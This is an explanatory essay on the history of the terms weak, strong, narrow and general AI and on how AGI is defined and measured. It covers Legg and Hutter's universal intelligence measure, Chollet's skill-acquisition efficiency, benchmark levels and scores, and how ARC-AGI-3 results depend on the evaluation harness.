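# Weak and Robust Artificial General Intelligence, and Whether AI Can Be Built with Limited Capability

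## Where the terms weak, strong, narrow and general AI come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a computer system that performs at or above human level on most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Its traditional opposite is narrow AI, a system competent at one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or recognising faces. Many systems in use today fit neither description, because they will attempt almost any task a person can describe but do some of them badly.

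An older pair of terms, weak AI and strong AI, causes more trouble, because people use "weak" for three different things. Philosophers use it for a thesis about minds. Lecture courses and popular accounts often use it for a system that does only one thing, even if it does it well. Forecasters use it for a general system that does many things unreliably. A chess program that beats the world champion is weak AI in the second sense but not the third, while a chatbot that drafts a contract and then miscounts the letters in a word is weak only in the third. A claim such as "weak AI is safe" is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker specifies the sense. Proposals to build AI with limited capability need the same clarification, because restricting a system to one task is a different problem from limiting its skill or independence.

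### Searle's thesis about minds

The terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" originally named two claims about the significance of computer simulations of human thinking. Searle (1980), a philosopher at Berkeley, distinguished them in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Weak AI, which he also called "cautious" AI, holds that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers formulate and test hypotheses more precisely. Strong AI holds that an appropriately programmed computer really is a mind, that it literally understands things, and that its program explains how humans understand them. Searle had no objection to weak AI but wanted to refute strong AI.

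Searle's main example came from Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, people answer no, even though the story doesn't say. Schank's program could do the same because it used a stored representation of what usually happens in restaurants.

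Searle then imagined doing such a program's work by hand. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, which they call a script, a story and questions, and rules in English for matching the symbols by shape alone. By following the rules, he returns answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the program has nothing that he lacks in the room, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

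One reply is that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do every calculation in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. A defender might then say that some subsystem of the man understands Chinese, but the only evidence for this is that he gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig leave the question open in *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of their standard AI textbook. Searle observed that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet, but most people would accept that a simulated addition is an addition. Whether thinking is more like the storm or the addition depends on one's theory of mental states.

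This distinction does not depend on performance. Searle stipulates that the answers from the room are as good as a native speaker's, and he still says there is no understanding. The program that advocates of strong AI credited with real understanding answered questions about restaurants. In its original sense, then, strong AI was a claim that people could make about a very narrow system, and improving the system's abilities would not make the claim true.

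### From the strength of a claim to the power of a machine

By the early 2000s the meanings of the terms had shifted. Russell and Norvig define the weak AI hypothesis as the claim that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and the strong AI hypothesis as the claim that machines that do so are actually thinking. Their strong hypothesis is close to Searle's, but their weak one is about what machines can do rather than about computers as a research tool for psychology. They add that most AI researchers take the weak hypothesis for granted and don't care about the strong one as long as their program works. Researchers with that attitude have little use for a term about inner understanding, which left the word "strong" available for another meaning.

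The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005) summarises a *Forbes* article in which Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, described strong AI as machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence. He put the hardware requirement at about 10 quadrillion calculations a second, enough by his estimate to match all the regions of the brain, and expected that much computing to cost $1,000 by around 2020. IBM's Blue Gene/L computer was then at 100 trillion, a hundredth of the target. Kurzweil treated strength as a quantity, whereas on Searle's definition no number of calculations a second would settle whether an AI is strong.

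Other writers combined the two senses. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) credits Searle with dividing AI into a general-purpose "strong" kind and a "weak" kind with a narrower purpose, then immediately quotes his actual definition, which is about minds. In the paper's example, a weak AI sorts pictures into cars, flowers and cats, while a strong AI does the same and also wonders what the car costs. Lecture notes from SFU, a Canadian university, define the terms by ability alone, calling an AI strong if it can do everything a human can do and weak if it can do something as well as a human or better. Some teachers still keep the distinctions separate. Aalto University's *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, part of an online course, treats narrow and general AI as one topic and the philosophical debate about weak and strong AI as another.

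The shift in meaning probably came easily, because a machine with a human mind would presumably also have a human's range of abilities. Anyone who expects the mind and the abilities to arrive together has little reason to use separate words for them.

### Narrow AI and artificial general intelligence

Kurzweil himself used "narrow" as the opposite of "strong". Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote his 2005 definition, which says that narrow AI performs a useful and specific function that once required human intelligence, and does so "at human levels or better". Narrow AI is therefore competent at its task by definition. In a passage that Treder reproduces, Kurzweil's examples include software that routes e-mail and phone calls, diagnoses heart disease, lands airplanes and guides weapons. He thought that modern civilisation would stop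 functioning without such software.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" is older than that definition. Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper on whether new technologies would destabilise relations between armed powers. He meant AI systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can gain general knowledge and reason with it, and can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise require human intelligence. They need not copy the brain or be "conscious", as long as they can replace human brains in tasks ranging from running a mine to planning a battle.

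Gubrud defined artificial general intelligence by what it could replace because he thought people limit the scale of production and war. They tire, make mistakes and resist orders. Machines that replaced them would remove that limit, and a factory could copy the machines without twenty years of schooling for each copy. He concluded that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability. His definition combines breadth, a high level of skill and the capacity to work without people, and it leaves out Searle's question about minds.

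The term "artificial general intelligence" spread only after it was invented a second time. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Goertzel recounts that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their provisional title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel asked friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel liked it only moderately, but he used it for the book, which by his account Springer published in 2005, and then more widely. He learned of Gubrud's paper some years later.

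Goertzel and Pennachin had two objections to using "strong AI" instead. First, they thought the opposite term, "weak AI", would insult the builders of existing systems and be inaccurate, since Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion in 1997, is "a rather strong chess player". Second, "strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy. Goertzel describes it as Searle's hypothesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind should count as having one, but this is roughly the view Searle was attacking.

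"AGI" began in this way as the name of a research aim. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) points out that the founders of the field in the 1950s and 1960s were largely after human-like general intelligence, whereas the systems in practical use were all plainly narrow until very recently. The new name distinguished the people who still pursued the original aim. Goertzel set no threshold for AGI, since an aim doesn't need one. He held that no real intelligence is totally general and that some systems are just more general than others. Companies now tend to use the term for a level of ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a 2025 statement from Google DeepMind, co-written by Legg, which describes AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". This use of the term lets people argue about whether a given system has reached AGI, and much of the present disagreement over the word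 is about that.

### How breadth arrived

Kurzweil expected narrow systems to become gradually less narrow as engineers refined their methods and combined them into more complex designs. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell treats this kind of expectation as a fallacy in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Commentators hailed Deep Blue as a first step toward more advanced AI, IBM said the same of its Watson system, and OpenAI's text generator GPT-3 was later described the same way. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, and his brother Stuart likened it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. Hubert Dreyfus thought the obstacle each time was the machines' lack of common sense.

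The criticism has held up well for Deep Blue, which never became a general system, but poorly for GPT-3, whose successors are among the broad systems now in use. Their breadth did not come mainly from combining narrow programs, however, and explaining where it came from requires defining some terms.

In machine learning, a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Nobody picks its skills in advance at this stage. The collection includes text about law, cookery and programming, and a model that predicts all of it well acquires some ability at each. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more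 deliberately chosen set of examples, for instance to make the model answer questions instead of merely continuing them. In reinforcement learning, the model tries something, a person or an automatic check scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Developers compare the results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It is separate from ability, since a system can be very good at a task and still use that skill for an end nobody wanted.

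### Two axes

Much of the confusion over "weak" goes away if systems are rated on two separate scales. The first runs from narrow to general and measures how many different kinds of task a system can do. The second runs from weak to robust and measures how dependable the system is across those tasks and how much help it needs. A robust system can handle unfamiliar tasks within its range, learn new skills there, and work without a person standing by. The placements below are rough judgements.

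| System | Narrow to general | Weak to robust, at that breadth |
|---|---|---|
| A modern chess engine | One game | Very robust: it beats the best humans and chooses every move itself |
| AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins | One family of problems in biology | Dependable on many proteins and less so on others; a scientist chooses the protein and judges the result |
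| A chatbot of 2023 | Nearly anything that fits into text | Weak: fluent and often wrong, so that a person has to check the answer and take the next step |
| A frontier agent of 2026, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps | At least as broad as the chatbot, with actions on a computer added | Considerably more robust, but uneven |

The chess engine is the standard example of "weak AI" in the drifted sense. It sits at the robust end of the second axis, but it is narrow. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI*, a practical sign of narrowness is that a system generally needs some human reprogramming to perform as well as before when the context or the specification changes a little. The engine, for example, needs an engineer when somebody changes the rules of the game. This differs from the chatbot of 2023, which needed a reader to catch mistakes on jobs well inside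 its range.

The second axis combines dependability and independence, though a system can have one without the other. AlphaFold's predictions can be good enough to build research on, but it does nothing until a scientist gives it a protein. An agent may work through a long task without help and still get an important step wrong. These situations are quite different for safety, so it is often better to say "dependable" or "independent" than to use "robust" for both.

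Chilson and Schwitzgebel would object to the first axis as well. They describe intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they argue that there are a great many possible goals and environments and that any way of weighting them is arbitrary. For any formula that gave a system a single score for generality, another equally plausible formula would give a very different score. They recommend that people stop classifying systems on a scale from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans in nearly all cognitive work), and they expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at tasks that look obvious. Their objection is strong against exact rankings but weaker against rough comparisons, since they grant that chess programs are narrow compared to humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

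Machine-learning researchers also use "robustness" to mean resistance to adversarial inputs, which are inputs deliberately altered to cause an error. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite procedures, including one published by Christian Szegedy and colleagues in 2014, that change an image in ways the human eye cannot detect and consistently cause an image classifier to mislabel it. Some researchers took such errors as proof that classifiers never learn the concepts behind the labels. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the classifiers are responding consistently to real features of the data that people cannot see. Under either explanation, a system may handle unfamiliar work reliably for months and still fail on the first adversarial input it receives, so good performance in ordinary use is poor evidence of this kind of robustness.

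## How generality is defined and measured

A chatbot is clearly more general than a chess engine, but comparing two broad systems is harder. It requires deciding which tasks count, how much weight each one gets, and whether it matters how a system acquired its skill. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that any such weighting is arbitrary. Researchers who have tried to define generality precisely have made these choices differently, and a system that scores well under one definition can score badly under another.

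### Performance across all possible environments

The most ambitious definition covers every task that a computer could simulate. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then replaced each part of that sentence with mathematics. They borrowed the setting from reinforcement learning. An agent and an environment take turns: the environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going, and the agent sends back an action. The agent's score is

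Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, or more exactly its policy, the rule that fixes how likely it is to take each action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, the rule that fixes how likely each observation and reward is. Chess is an environment, and so is guessing how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins.
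- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that pay out a total reward of no more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
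- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the total, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

The weights are needed because E is infinite, and infinitely many environments cannot have equal shares. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is preferable. They point out that ordinary intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Under this weighting, an agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average.

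Deep Blue gets a very low score on this measure, which fits the ordinary judgement that it is narrow. It plays chess extremely well, but the measure gives chess little weight because chess is complex, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing anywhere else. Legg and Hutter show that a crude learner, which keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action and usually repeats the best one, would score higher.

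They also claim the converse, that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. An invented example with only four environments shows to what extent this is true.

| Environment | Weight | Generalist's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| D | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
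| Weighted total | | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The specialist wins although it nearly fails in three of the four environments. Deep Blue scored low both because it has only one speciality and because that speciality is complicated. A specialist in something simple loses much less. Legg and Hutter's claim becomes true towards the top of the scale, but mainly for environments with large weights. An agent that scores 0.9 in this example has lost 0.1, and it could have lost all of that in environment C, where its reward would then be only 0.2. Most tasks people care about, such as surgery or running a company, would take very long programs to describe and would therefore have tiny weights, so an agent could have an excellent score and still do them badly.

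The weights also depend on the choice of reference machine, the idealised computer on which the programs run. If the rules of chess were built into that machine, chess would have a short program and Deep Blue's score would rise sharply. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change the ranking of agents. They suggest allowing only simple machines and expect that the choice would then matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they concede that nobody has found an elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for these weights. Without Occam's razor, the measure needs other weights, because the unweighted sum is undefined.

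No one can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure computes K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable, which means that a calculation can approach the score, but no one can confirm that it has reached it. Legg and Hutter had suggested generating random programs, treating each as an environment and weighting the agent's results by program length. They regarded their formula as a definition and building a usable test as a separate project.

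Legg and Hutter's definition ignores how an agent gets its results. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table of stored answers. Legg and Hutter reply that if such a machine did well across a wide enough range of environments, it would count as highly intelligent, however absurd its method. They treat Searle's Chinese room the same way, since they think understanding matters only if it changes performance.

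### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks that how a system achieves its skill is what matters. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he describes skill as merely the output of intelligence. With unlimited data, or unlimited time to build in knowledge, a developer can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it can barely generalise. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some scope of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it has built in at the start), its experience, and the generalisation difficulty (roughly how far the tasks go beyond what it has prepared for). *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the idea as the speed of learning divided by the amount of experience, knowledge and built-in structure.

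Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after a hundred practice games and the other after ten million. They would score equally on a test of final skill, but the first is far more intelligent under Chollet's definition. A third program, written by an engineer specifically for this game, plays perfectly from the first move but counts as having almost no intelligence, because all of its skill comes from its priors. Block's table of stored answers would also rate very low for the same reason.

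The AI researcher Richard Ngo draws a related distinction between two ways of building capable systems. In the task-based approach, developers train a system on each task they want it to do. In the generalisation-based approach, a system uses what it learned elsewhere to do new tasks with little or no training on those tasks. A task-based system and a generalisation-based one could pass the same thousand tests and still perform differently on a new task, so a list of completed tasks is incomplete evidence of generality.

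Learning efficiency alone doesn't establish breadth, since a system could learn very quickly within a small family of tasks. This is why Chollet's definition includes a scope of tasks. For general AI, he recommends using the human range of tasks and comparing the system with humans who start with similar knowledge.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people ordinarily mean by the word. An experienced surgeon who now learns slowly still has something that most people would call intelligence, and an employer may care about little else. In practice, it is also very hard to quantify the priors and experience of a model trained on an enormous collection of text. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, credits Chollet's approach with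 setting a standard that is hard to meet just by adding training data, but warns that his benchmarks may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

### A grid of performance and generality

Most uses of the term "AGI" concern what a system can do now. A common reference for this is a Google DeepMind grid, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, including Legg, proposed in *Levels of AGI* (2023). According to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), they define performance as how well a system does a given task compared with humans, and generality as the range of tasks on which it reaches a target threshold. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the thresholds for the upper levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

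| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None |
| 1, Emerging | About that of an unskilled person |
| 2, Competent | The 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | The 90th percentile |
| 4, Virtuoso | The 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human |

Each level comes in a narrow and a general version. As reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), the general version covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is Virtuoso Narrow AI. *AGI*, an overview of definitions by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reports that the framework classes systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini as Emerging AGI because they have some ability in many domains but are below the median skilled person in most.

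Rating depth and breadth separately is an improvement, because AlphaGo and a chatbot no longer have to be ranked on a single scale. The grid leaves out autonomy, which OpenAI's 2018 charter includes in its definition of AGI. The grid's lowest general level, Emerging AGI, has caused some confusion. If it counts as AGI, then AGI had already arrived by 2023, which few people in the debate over the term would accept. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* identifies this as a general risk of performance-based definitions, which can be so loose that existing systems trivially meet them. Specifying the level when citing the grid would help avoid this confusion.

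According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mainly object that the grid treats generality as binary. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI* adds one column between narrow and general, for a diverse set of tasks across several domains. A system that handled every kind of office work but no scientific research would fit in that column but has no good place in the original grid.

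Another weakness is that a system need only reach the threshold on "most" tasks, so, as with Legg and Hutter's sum, strength on some tasks can hide failure on others. A system at the 95th percentile on 60 per cent of tasks and the 5th percentile on the rest would meet the requirement for Expert, while one at the 55th percentile on every task would meet only the requirement for Competent. Yet the second system is the better choice for a job when nobody knows in advance which tasks it will involve.

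The percentiles also require an agreed list of tasks and results from skilled people on those tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which presents itself as a successor to the grid, finds that existing benchmarks still don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Some companies have avoided the problem by defining AGI by its economic effects, and METR's overview lists $100 billion in profits as one such threshold. Profits are easier to measure than abilities, but a company could in principle earn that much from one narrow system.

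### A score built from human ability tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its tasks are based on more than a century of psychological research into which tests cover the range of human mental ability. The framework comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which researchers built by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues started with a version of the theory that had sixteen broad abilities, dropped six physical or sensory ones, and derived ten domains for machines from the rest. Each domain counts for 10 per cent of the total score, and 100 per cent means AGI.

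| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's scores on individual abilities are more informative than its total of 57 per cent. It had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new information from recent experience. Its score for retrieval, which includes recalling facts without inventing them, was the same as GPT-4's. Hendrycks and colleagues call such an uneven profile "jagged". OpenAI has since released much more capable models, so the total describes AI in 2025 and is not an estimate for today's systems.

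Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the ten domains equally. A system that scored 90 per cent on speed and zero on memory storage would get 9 points from the two domains, and he doubts that anything unable to retain new information across sessions deserves to be called generally intelligent. Scoring a system by its worst domain would prevent other strengths from making up for a missing ability, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero, which would hide all the progress between them. For most purposes it seems better to publish the ten domain scores and treat the total as a convenient summary.

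Legg and Hutter had raised a deeper objection in 2007, in reply to an earlier proposal to judge machines by human psychological tests. Such tests assume that the test taker is not simply a collection of separate routines for answering common test questions, which is true of people. People who do well on one test tend to do well on many others, so a good result on one is evidence about the rest. A developer, however, can train a machine for each kind of question separately. Legg and Hutter cite a program that got a respectable IQ score but would have been nearly useless for anything else.

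Hendrycks and colleagues make it harder to train for the test by specifying abilities and sample tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and by inviting assessors to use the best tests available at the time. A developer who knows the ten domains can still train for those. Their definition also excludes specialised economic skills and compares a system with one educated person rather than with the combined expertise of all educated people, so finding out whether AI can replace an engineer, or outdo every engineer, requires a different measure.

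### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

Chollet's definition has had the most demanding practical test, a series of benchmarks that began with his 2019 paper. Each task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and the test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so memorising answers does not help. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that 913 teams entered the first competition in 2020, and that the winner solved about 20 per cent of the tasks with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models made little progress until late 2024, when developers began to release models that reason at length before they answer.

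Later models may have learned the test itself as well as the skill it is meant to measure. While ARC Prize was checking Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning used the benchmark's code for matching numbers to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. ARC Prize concludes that the benchmark's data was well represented in the model's training. A developer could also generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers with a program and train a model on the correct solutions. High scores would then come from experience, which Chollet's definition is meant to discount. For the same reason, the forecasting site Metaculus once considered a yearly AGI benchmark with new tasks each year that developers would not know in advance.

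ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move and sometimes click on a square. The player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The designers allowed no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, only basic notions such as objects that persist and things that fall. To check that two games were different enough, they tested whether a single program that solved both could be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions joined together. This is a practical test related to Legg and Hutter's use of program length.

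The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. Reasoning between actions does not count towards the score. The foundation argues that counting actions penalises blind trial and error and allows a direct comparison with humans. The score captures only part of Chollet's definition, though, because it leaves out everything the model learned in training. At launch, the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent, while human testers had shown that people could solve every game.

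Scores rose quickly after that, though some of the rise was unrelated to the models themselves. To play a game, a language model needs a harness, the surrounding software that shows it each screen, passes on its moves and controls how much of the history it sees. In July 2026 OpenAI examined why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from only its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning, and summarising old material instead of deleting it, raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut the text the model produced to about a sixth. OpenAI estimates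 that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the same scale, so "humans can solve 100 per cent" refers to what people can solve collectively rather than to a typical person's performance.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize found an even larger effect in its own runs. In September 2026 it tested GPT-6 Astra on a private set of games. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the hidden reasoning and summarises long histories, using features the developer designed for the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results for each reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

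| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two most widely circulated figures, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, are the best results on each harness and come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that even with reasoning effort set to none, the model on the adapter scores 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness. TNW also points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra's best result is 62.7 per cent, still a very large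 improvement over Sol's.

Whether Astra matches people at these games therefore depends on which system one means. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize says the model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. That figure was obtained with the adapter. The baseline is demanding because it is the median number of actions among players who finished the level.

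ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness compares companies fairly and that a future AGI should be able to cope with it. OpenAI answers that its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning available and run that way in its products. OpenAI has the better argument about how to judge a system's generality, because the people who set the human baseline did not have to forget their thoughts after every move. Knowledge of the task itself would disqualify a harness, because a person would then have contributed part of the skill. Keeping a model's reasoning and summarising its history adds no knowledge of any particular game.

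The line is harder to draw when the harness includes tools. In a third setup, called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code, and it built its own software for each game. For one maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to navigate, fight and predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no such help. Chollet's definition, however, counts software as an acquired skill if the model writes it after encountering a new game, and as a prior if an engineer supplied it beforehand.

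It makes most sense to attribute generality to the whole system, meaning the model together with its software (the harness), and to report both the model and the harness. ARC Prize has begun to do this and now distinguishes results by harness on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. A low score for a model in one harness shows only that this combination failed. Changing how the same model stores its history can produce a far more capable system without any further training.

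Even the 99.9 per cent covers a small part of what Chollet set out to measure. His foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, whereas the test consists of short games with fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove this. Nor can anyone tell from the scores whether a developer trained its model on large numbers of similar games. Still, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, and this proved wrong within six months. It found that once a frontier model has grasped how a game works, the model generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

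### Whether any intelligence is general

Some researchers think the generality that all these measures are meant to capture doesn't exist. The mathematical form of this objection is the no-free-lunch theorem, associated with David Wolpert, which implies that every problem-solving method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. For example, a program might see the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and have to guess the third. Whatever the first two digits are, one of the eight possible sequences continues with 0 and another with 1, so every rule for guessing is right in exactly four cases out of eight.

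Legg and Hutter replied to this objection that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because it assumes equal weights and they give more weight to simple environments. The reply is correct, but the choice of weights can then be disputed instead. If the world were no more regular than a random string, Occam's razor and learning of any kind would be useless. People do learn from experience, which is good evidence that the problems they meet are very unrepresentative of all mathematically possible problems.

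Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, made the argument less formally on a podcast in December 2025. He said that humans seem general only because they judge themselves on the problems they can imagine, and that there are many they cannot imagine. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him as concluding that the concept of general intelligence is "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* says Hassabis accused LeCun of a category error.

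LeCun's argument works against the claim that a system can do every possible task, but hardly anyone who uses the term AGI claims this, and Goertzel, who popularised the term, rejected it. If the argument makes an error, it is to treat "general" as "universal". Fast Company reports the common response that people can be generalists without being the best at everything, especially compared with a machine such as a calculator. Chollet's definition likewise measures intelligence only over a stated scope. For practical purposes, the relevant scope is the work that people do or would like done. A system that could learn nearly all of it would have the same effects on jobs, science and security even if it failed at problems nobody will ever meet.

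LeCun's point is a stronger objection to the choice of scope. A range of tasks drawn from human life leaves out abilities that people lack, and machines already have some of these. AlphaFold, for example, calculates the shapes of proteins, which no biologist can predict by inspection. Hendrycks and colleagues cap their score at 10 points per domain, so a system far better at mathematics than any educated adult would score no higher than one that matched an educated adult. A system could therefore fall well short of AGI on a human scale and still do important things that no human can.

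## What separates weakly general AI from robust general AI

Two systems can attempt the same wide range of tasks but need very different amounts of supervision. Forecasters, policy writers and critics of AI disagree about when a general system counts as robust rather than weak, and some of their tests measure something other than robustness.

### The two Metaculus questions

In January 2020, Metaculus opened a question about when the first AGI would appear, later changing the heading to "weakly general AI". In August 2020, it added a harder question about the "first general AI system". Each question defines its AI system by four tests. The weaker tests below come from the original text of the first question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The stronger ones come from *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the harder question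 on Manifold, another forecasting site.

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for chatbots | Passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to unmask it |
| Knowledge | At least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | At least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, in a large set of exam questions compiled by Hendrycks and colleagues |
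| Problem-solving | Does as well as the top quarter of students in SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | At least 90% on interview-level programming problems, counting only its first answer |
| Action | Learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explores all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |
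| People who could do all this | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |

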